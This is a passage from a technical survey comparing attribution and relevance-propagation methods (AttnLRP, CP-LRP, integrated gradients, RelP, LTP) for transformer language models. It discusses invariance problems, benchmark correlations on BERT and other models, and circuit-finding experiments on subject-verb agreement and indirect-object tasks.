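In this example, AttnLRP's scores are exactly half of gradient times input, so the ranking stays the same. More generally, each step of AttnLRP's attention rules is gradient times input, with a factor of 1/2 wherever two input-dependent quantities are multiplied. In a full attention head the ranking can change, because the relevance of queries and keys is halved twice and the relevance of values only once. In a deep network, relevance that passes through many products is also halved more often than relevance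 that bypasses them through a skip connection.

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on vision transformers and on language models including Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, and report that it was more faithful than the alternatives. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) cite its question-answering scores in *Always Keep Your Promises*. The highest-scoring token lay inside the answer in 94% of cases, and the overlap between the highlighted tokens and the answer (IoU) was 0.84. These scores measure whether relevance falls on the answer. A model that has to copy an answer from a passage also needs the question and the surrounding sentence, but relevance assigned to those words does not raise the scores.

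### The order of multiplication

Halving works for two factors but causes trouble with three. You and colleagues apply it to $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. A program can compute this product in two ways:

- If it computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the last multiplication gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair. The scores are 6, 6 and 12.
- If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the scores are 12, 6 and 6.

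The two programs compute the same function, so AttnLRP's rule for products violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks that behave identically get the same explanations. Earlier work showed similar violations for ReLU and batch normalisation layers.

As the section on faithfulness noted, the leave-one-out effect of each factor is 24, so no attribution that conserves the output can match all three. Gradient times input matches them, and its total is three times the output, as follows from Euler's theorem. A defender of conservation would want each factor to get 8, its Shapley value. Treating the whole product as a single operation with three factors can give this result. Conservation therefore doesn't require the uneven scores, which come from dividing relevance one multiplication at a time.

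You et al. looked for the same problem in a small attention network without a softmax, so the program could compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. They trained the network on images of handwritten digits, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, until it reached 85% accuracy, and ran both versions with the same weights.

| Method | Correlation between versions | Correlation with leave-one-out, first and second version |
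|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37, −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07, −0.07 |

AttnLRP's scores changed because the order of multiplication affects how relevance is divided. In $(QK^\top)V$, the values get half of the relevance and the queries and keys get a quarter each. In $Q(K^\top V)$, the queries get half and the keys and values get a quarter each. A pixel that matters mainly through its value therefore loses relevance when the program switches from the first order to the second.

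Integrated gradients gives the same scores for both versions but still disagrees with the leave-one-out effects, so passing the invariance test is not enough. The negative correlation is hard to interpret because You et al. divided each set of scores by its sum before calculating correlations, and dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every score. This could have affected any of the correlations in their study, and they don't say how often a sum was negative.

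Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, so a program can't reorder them. The example still affects how to read AttnLRP scores, because the share that goes to a query, key or value depends partly on the number of multiplications between it and the output. You et al. suggest applying a single rule to a larger attention block, much as canonization merges batch normalisation into a convolution, but they haven't tested this.

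### Leave-one-out effects in BERT

The most direct comparison of CP-LRP and AttnLRP uses BERT, a 12-layer language model. You et al. explained two versions of it that classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The SST dataset contains short texts, and IMDB contains long reviews. They correlated each attribution with the leave-one-out effects of single tokens and calculated the area between the two removal curves, where a larger area is better. For the IMDB curves, they removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save time.

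| Method | SST: correlation | SST: area | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores everything else in the network.

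On SST, CP-LRP correlates much better with the leave-one-out effects than AttnLRP does, but AttnLRP has a slightly larger area between the removal curves. On IMDB, CP-LRP scores higher on both measures, though the difference in correlation is negligible. You et al. suggest that long reviews contain more correlated features, which would make individual removals less informative.

Ranking tokens by their true individual effects (first row) gives a smaller area on the removal curves than either LRP method, and on IMDB the area is less than half as large. This can happen because leave-one-out effects miss redundancy, such as two words that both express approval of the film. The larger blocks used for the IMDB curves add to the mismatch. Removal curves and correlation with single removals therefore measure different things, and the table doesn't show that either LRP method is better overall.

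CP-LRP's better correlation on SST is surprising because hiding a token also changes the attention weights, which CP-LRP treats as fixed. In the small head above, hiding the second value and its logit shifts all the attention to the first, so the output rises from 9.2 to 10. The second value's true effect is therefore −0.8, but CP-LRP scores it 0.2.

Ignoring the change in attention may still be better than estimating it badly. You et al. name two possible errors in propagation through the softmax. First, equal logits produce equal, nonzero attention weights by default, and these weights can receive relevance even if they reflect no evidence in the input. Second, the Taylor expansion can be inaccurate for changes as large as a removal. The small head shows the second error when both logits are 10, which makes the weights 0.5 each and the output 6. Setting the first logit to zero lowers the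 output by 4, and setting the second to zero raises it by 4. AttnLRP gives the logits scores of 10 and −10, which have the right signs but overstate the effects by a factor of 2.5.

### Which layers make the difference

You and colleagues then switched only some of BERT's layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP.

| Layers switched to CP-LRP | SST: correlation | SST: area | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
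| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 11 and 12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, most of the gain in correlation comes from the upper half of the network. Layer 10 alone raises the correlation to 0.32, the largest effect of any single layer. You et al. conclude that most of the harm from the softmax rule occurs in the middle and later layers.

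The IMDB results only partly support this conclusion. Switching the first seven to nine layers gave the best correlation, 0.30, while switching only the last two lowered it to 0.20. But those two layers accounted for most of the increase in area, so switching them improves the result on one test and worsens it on the other.

The ablation also shows that the difference between 0.79 and 0.83 on SST is weak evidence that one method is better than the other. Keeping AttnLRP in layer 1 and switching the remaining layers to the other method raises the area from 0.79 to 0.98 without lowering the correlation. A mixture of the two methods may therefore work better than either alone, but You and colleagues chose and scored these mixtures on the same data, so the best one needs testing on new texts.

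They acknowledge that the study covers only one real transformer, a toy function and a simple attention network, and that hiding tokens may produce inputs unlike BERT's training data. They also acknowledge that they compared only a few propagation rules and offer no tested replacement.

### Comparisons on other models

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* compares the same two treatments of attention in models that identify cell types from gene activity. The scores are again areas between removal curves.

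| Method | Pythia-410M | Gemma2-2B | scGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 1.198 | 1.085 | 4.948 |
| AttnLRP | 1.283 | 0.945 | 5.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.160 | 0.068 | −1.576 |
| Gradient times input | −0.600 | −0.121 | 0.268 |

Pythia and Gemma are language models adapted to read lists of genes, and scGPT was built for gene data. AttnLRP outperforms freezing the attention weights by 7% and 4% on two of these models, while freezing them does better by 15% on the third. Both methods are far better than gradient times input on all three. The final rule sets for all three models freeze the normalisation factor, so LRP's advantage over gradient times input may come from that rule rather than the attention rule, but the study didn't test the normalisation rule separately.

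In a further experiment, the researchers added a second network to scGPT that predicts how cells respond when a gene is altered. Replacing AttnLRP with frozen attention weights in the added network barely changed the ranking of genes, with a rank correlation of 0.999 for genes in the same cell and 0.946 for genes across all cells. But the two rankings were likely to agree closely, because the added network has only two transformer layers and the twelve layers of scGPT below it kept the same rules.

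Lee and Millan Arias's software, DynamicLRP, assigns a rule to each elementary operation, such as addition or multiplication, so it can explain new architectures without special code. It had rules for 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models. On a vision transformer, they sent relevance only through the values and skipped the softmax. The area between the removal curves was 1.46, the same as for AttnLRP, so passing relevance through the softmax evidently brought no benefit on this test. Gradient times input scored −0.003 and integrated gradients 0.10. The paper's text and table name different image datasets, but this doesn't affect the comparison between methods.

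Working with single operations makes the software general, but makes the attribution depend on how the programmer wrote the model. Any rule that divides products one multiplication at a time has the same problem with $x_1x_2x_3$. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each term, which Bach and colleagues rejected because it ignores signs.

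### Relevance that goes to positions

Attention alone does not account for word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing LRP methods lose the relevance of this information and therefore violate conservation.

Some models add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer. Suppose a token contributes 2 to one entry of the sum, its position contributes 1, and that entry has a relevance of 6. The epsilon rule with a negligible constant gives 4 to the token and 2 to the position. An attribution that reports only the token's 4 omits a third of the relevance. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the position is considered part of the input. Ali and colleagues checked conservation for the combined vector, so their total included the position's relevance.

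Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. The positional rule of Bakish and colleagues assigns the rotation half of the rotated query's relevance and half of the rotated key's. The rule applies at every layer, and each layer has its own positional score. It needs a method such as AttnLRP that sends relevance to the queries and keys, which CP-LRP does not do.

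Separate positional scores could provide information that token scores can't. The language models in the single-cell study read genes in order of activity, and most of the relevance went to the first few. Token scores alone don't show whether the models relied on those particular genes or on their place in the list.

Bakish and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed AttnLRP on text and image models, and that positional relevance alone sometimes did too. The method's last step adds up only the positive scores for each token, so the final attribution doesn't conserve the output, even though they present the method as a way to restore conservation. The improvement must come from the additional routes, from discarding negative scores, or from both.

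### Conservation or the choice of paths

Several of these results suggest that the transformer rules don't work because they conserve total relevance. Integrated gradients scores add up to a fixed total by design, but they were almost uncorrelated with leave-one-out effects in BERT and did badly on the vision transformer. AttnLRP loses relevance in the softmax and CP-LRP does not, but their removal curves are about equally good.

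The choice of paths matters. Switching six layers of BERT from AttnLRP to CP-LRP raised the correlation on SST from 0.22 to 0.55. The switch stops relevance from flowing through the softmax, but it also doubles the relevance that goes to the values, which no longer share it with the attention weights. The doubling matters because a skip connection carries relevance past each attention layer. You et al. attribute the gain to the softmax, but their experiment can't separate the two changes.

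One more version would separate the two explanations. It would halve the relevance at each attention layer, as AttnLRP does, then pass one half to the values and discard the other. This version uses the same paths as CP-LRP but doesn't conserve relevance. If its correlation on SST stayed near 0.52, closing the softmax route would explain the gain. If it fell back toward 0.22, the gain would come from giving the values their full share, and the case for conserving relevance at each layer would be much stronger. A similar test would freeze the normalisation factor and shrink the relevance that passes through it. Relevance patching, which applies such rules to a model's internal components, allows a more direct check because one can replace each component's activation and measure the effect.

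## Relevance rules for internal components of language models

Activation patching measures a component's effect on the output by replacing its activation with the value from a second input. It takes one forward pass per component, which is slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the effects at once. Relevance patching (RelP) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP. Comparing both estimates with the effects measured by activation patching shows whether a propagation rule predicts those effects better than the gradient does.

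### From gradients to relevance coefficients

Let $a_j(x)$ be a component's activation on the original input and $a_j(x')$ its activation on the second input. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates the effect of patching as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AP}}_j = \big(a_j(x) - a_j(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{x}$$

RelP, which Nanda also co-authored, keeps the activation difference and changes the second factor:

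$$\widehat{\mathrm{AP}}_j = \big(a_j(x) - a_j(x')\big)\, c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the component's relevance per unit of activation, so $R_j = a_j(x)\,c_j$. If a component's activation is a list of numbers, $R_j$ is the sum of the elementwise products. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a rule for each type of layer, but their experiments used only some of them.

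| Layer | Rule | Models that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Treat the standard deviation as a constant. | All eight |
| Activation function (GELU or SiLU) | Treat the ratio of output to input as a constant. | All eight |
| Linear layer | LRP-0, with the epsilon and gamma rules as alternatives. | All eight, with LRP-0 |
| Product of two signals | Give half of the relevance to each factor. | Qwen2 and Gemma2 |
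| Attention | Treat the attention weights as constants. | None |

GELU and SiLU are smooth activation functions similar to the ReLU. In a linear layer, LRP-0 passes back the same coefficient as the gradient. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP therefore differed from attribution patching only in the normalisation layers and the activation functions.

### The indirect-object experiment

The main test used prompts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", which a good model completes with "Anna". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of prompts, swapping the two people's roles in the second prompt of each pair. They used the difference between the logits of the two possible answers as the output to explain.

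They patched the outputs of attention layers, the outputs of MLPs (the fully connected part of each transformer layer), and the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output). The table shows the correlation of each estimate with the true patching effects. AtP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | MLP: AtP, RelP | Attention: AtP, RelP | Residual stream: AtP, RelP |
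|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551, 0.993 | 0.961, 0.982 | 0.671, 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507, 0.967 | 0.981, 0.986 | 0.728, 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717, 0.981 | 0.933, 0.965 | 0.684, 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |
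| Gemma2-2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention in GPT-2 Small, where both methods were accurate. For attention outputs, the gain was large only in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B, and in the other models the two correlations differed by at most 0.032. For MLP outputs, RelP's correlation was above 0.94 in every model except Qwen2-7B, the largest of the eight, where RelP accounted for only 30–39% of the variation in the true effects.

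A single bad estimate can bring a correlation close to zero, so a correlation of 0.006 doesn't mean that attribution patching failed at every MLP. If four components have effects of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the estimates are 1, 2, 3 and 0.67, the correlation is about zero although three estimates are exact. In GPT-2 Small, attribution patching was especially unreliable at the first MLP, which Nanda had already identified as a problem. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method whose estimates were all twice the true effects would have a correlation of 1.

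### Why a frozen factor can predict patching better

Patching often changes an activation a lot, while the gradient describes only small changes. Take an output that reads one direction $w$ from a vector after dividing the vector by its length:

$$f(x) = \frac{w^\top x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

If the patched vector has the same length as the original, treating the length as a constant gives the exact effect. Attribution patching is then off by $f(x)(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. If the patch changes only the length, attribution patching gives the right effect and treating the length as a constant gives the wrong one. The table shows both cases for the vector $(3, 4)$, reading along the first coordinate.

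| Patched vector | True effect | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | 1.2 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

The indirect-object prompts probably favour RelP for this reason. Swapping two names should change the direction of many activations much more than their length. Prompts that differ in more ways could favour it less.

The rule for activation functions can help too. GELU multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Suppose patching changes $z$ from −1 to 1. The output rises from −0.16 to 0.84, so the true effect, measured as original output minus patched output, is −1. Attribution patching uses the slope at $z = -1$, which is −0.08, and estimates 0.17, which has the wrong sign. RelP instead uses the ratio of output to input, $\Phi(-1) = 0.16$, and estimates −0.32, which is too small in magnitude but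 has the right sign.

Conservation can't directly explain the better estimates, even though these rules were designed to conserve relevance. The two-neuron network from earlier sections has an output of 13 on its first input and 16 on its second. RelP estimates its patching effects, −9 and 6, exactly. They add up to −3, the difference between the outputs, not 13. Conservation fixes the sum of $a_j(x)\,c_j$, but not the sum of $a_j(x')\,c_j$, which RelP subtracts. The version of RelP in this experiment also used the ordinary gradient for attention, which generally doesn't conserve relevance.

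Conservation may still help indirectly. For a one-input function with $f(0) = 0$, conservation requires $c = f(a)/a$, the average slope between zero and the current activation. An average slope can predict a large change better than the slope at a single point, as the GELU example shows.

The experiment's results show that deliberately departing from the gradient can make an attribution more faithful, if faithfulness means predicting the effects of patching. The experiment didn't include the epsilon or gamma rule, so it provides no evidence about noise reduction or sparsity as reasons for choosing a rule.

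### Which rule does the work

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the rules one at a time. On GPT-2 Large, the rise from 0.006 to 0.956 must come from the normalisation rule, the activation rule or the two together. Running RelP twice more, with only one of these rules each time, would show which of these explanations is right for that model.

The closest available ablation is of GIM, a related method introduced in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). GIM also freezes the normalisation factor, but in addition it rescales gradients and adjusts the softmax temperature during the backward pass. Each of the three changes improved the results in the ablation, though why each one helps remains an open question.

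The softmax adjustment addresses a form of redundancy that the paper calls attention self-repair. Suppose an attention head averages values of 10, 10 and 0, with logits of 5, 5 and 0. Its output is 9.97. Setting the first logit to zero only lowers the output to 9.93, because the attention moves to the second token, which has the same value. Setting both high logits to zero lowers it to 6.67. The gradient for each logit is close to zero, although the two together have a large effect. Patching one logit at a time also misses this joint effect, so a method that corrects for self-repair may find better circuits but agree less with the results of single patches.

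### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

A circuit is a small set of components that produces a particular behavior. To find one, researchers can score every component and keep those that score above a threshold. Sparse feature circuits use the features of sparse autoencoders as components. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning.

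Two measures evaluate a circuit $C$ in a model $M$:

$$\mathrm{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \mathrm{Completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer. $m(C)$ is its value when every component outside the circuit is set to its average activation, $m(M \setminus C)$ when only the circuit's components are, and $m(\varnothing)$ when all components are. Suppose the full model scores 3, the circuit alone 2.5, the rest of the model 0.75 and the fully averaged model 0.5. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.8, where the ideal is 1, and its completeness is 0.1, where the ideal is 0. This completeness is unrelated to the requirement that scores add up to a difference in output.

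Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for the circuit that lets Pythia-70M choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They used 300 examples to find circuits and 100 others to test them, and left the first third of the network out of the evaluation. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it.

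RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, which needs several times as much computation. RelP did better for neurons, and for features when the error terms of the attention and MLP autoencoders were removed. These terms hold whatever an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Removing the error terms of the residual stream severely damaged performance, so the named features did not fully explain the behavior.

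This is weaker evidence about the scores than the indirect-object experiment. Circuit faithfulness depends only on which components pass the threshold, so it can't detect errors in the size of a score. The model is also very small, and the task has a single-word answer and a ready-made second input for each sentence.

### Tests by other groups

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently developed the same method and tested it on a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, they also froze the attention weights. On subject-verb agreement, RelP beat integrated gradients computed with 10 backward passes in almost all settings. The main exception was autoencoder features of the residual stream. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

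Much of the difference from the 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M may come from how a neuron is defined. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside each MLP, before its last linear layer mixes them. Circuits built from these activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs when both were scored with integrated gradients. The choice of components can therefore matter more than the choice of attribution method.

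They also scored the connections between neurons. RelP worked best when they blocked the paths through other MLPs, so that each score measured only a direct effect. About 100,000 connections then gave a faithfulness of over 80%.

RelP had no clear advantage over attribution patching on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, where the components are whole attention heads and MLPs. The benchmark measures how far a circuit's faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuit sizes, so lower scores are better. On Llama 3.1, RelP and a version of attribution patching that scores connections both averaged 0.08 over five tasks. Arora and colleagues reported only the best of several RelP variants, which could make RelP look slightly better than it is. On the benchmark's indirect-object task, both methods scored 0.01. Attribution patching can therefore be good enough to find a circuit even though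 its estimates of individual effects are sometimes poor.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use RelP more cautiously, to generate hypotheses. They followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M. At each stage they ranked neurons by activation times coefficient, without a second input, then intervened on the top neurons. They replaced the neurons' activations with averages to test whether the neurons were necessary, and with activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number to test whether they were sufficient.

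In Pythia-1B, the number of top neurons needed to pass both tests at 50% was 42 after 8,000 training steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. At the end of training, 18 neurons and one attention head captured the model's main route for handling agreement.

The interventions confirm that the selected neurons matter, but they can't detect important neurons that RelP ranked too low. A better ranking might reach 50% with fewer neurons, so a change in the count during training could partly reflect a change in how well RelP works.

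### Layer-wise Target Propagation

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) presents LTP, a method that takes the vector the model's last layer uses to compute the chosen token's logit and passes it backward through the network. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that reaches it. This is again an activation times a coefficient, so LTP resembles RelP without a second input.

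LTP's default rules closely match AttnLRP's. LTP freezes the normalisation factor and, at each product, splits relevance equally between the two terms being multiplied, so half of the relevance in attention goes to the values.

Jantsch and colleagues compare LTP with attribution patching but not with RelP, which they cite. They set attention heads and MLP neurons to zero in order of their scores, and test both methods on completing factual statements and on the indirect-object task. The table shows the area under the curve for keeping only the top components minus the area for removing them, so higher is better.

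| Model | Facts: AtP, LTP | Indirect object: AtP, LTP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.4, 123.5 | 84.4, 86.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 120.8, 136.5 | 76.3, 127.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.0, 104.4 | 32.3, 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.7, 187.6 | 54.1, 126.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 107.7, 143.8 | 104.5, 172.2 |
| GPT-2 Large | 230.7, 191.1 | 142.0, 112.3 |

LTP performs best on every model except GPT-2 Large. But on the indirect-object task, simply ranking components by the activation size of attention heads beats LTP on Llama-3.1-8B (scoring 92.9) and Qwen3-4B (scoring 82.5).

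Scores above 100 mean that the reduced network gave the correct token a higher probability than the full model did. Keeping components that support the answer and dropping those that oppose it therefore raises the score, even if the reduced network no longer behaves like the full model. The benchmark that Arora and colleagues used penalises such overshooting.

The result for GPT-2 Large is surprising because attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 for MLP outputs on the same model. The two experiments used the same type of task but differed in almost everything else. The experiment that produced the 0.006 correlation patched whole MLP outputs with values from a second prompt and correlated the sizes of the effects, while the other set single heads and neurons to zero and used only their ranking. A direct comparison of RelP and LTP would need to use the same choices for both methods.

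Jantsch and colleagues also compared LTP with activation patching on the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B. The two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of their top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly arbitrary. Among the heads that had an effect, the rank correlation was 0.905.

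They also varied how LTP divides relevance, which gives the most direct evidence on whether conservation matters here. They changed the division in one type of layer at a time and kept the default in the other. The table shows results for the indirect-object task on Llama-3.1-8B. The first column is the share of relevance given to the values in attention, or to the ungated signal in MLPs, and the rest goes to the queries and keys, or to the gate.

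| Share | Varied in attention | Varied in MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.1 | 144.4 |
| 0.1 | 53.8 | 153.4 |
| 0.3 | 70.2 | 132.5 |
| 0.5 | 87.7 | 87.7 |
| 0.7 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 29.1 | 45.0 |

In the MLPs, every division conserves relevance equally well because the two shares always add up to 1, but the scores range from 45.0 to 153.4, and the equal split is far from the best. In attention, a share of 1 amounts to freezing the attention weights. This avoids the softmax, where LTP loses relevance, but gives the lowest score in the column. These results cover one task and one model, and overshooting raises the score, so they don't show which division best predicts patching effects. Arora and colleagues froze the attention weights and still found accurate circuits for subject-verb agreement. Freezing may do more harm on the indirect-object task because that task relies on heads that control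 where later heads attend, and freezing removes that influence from the scores.
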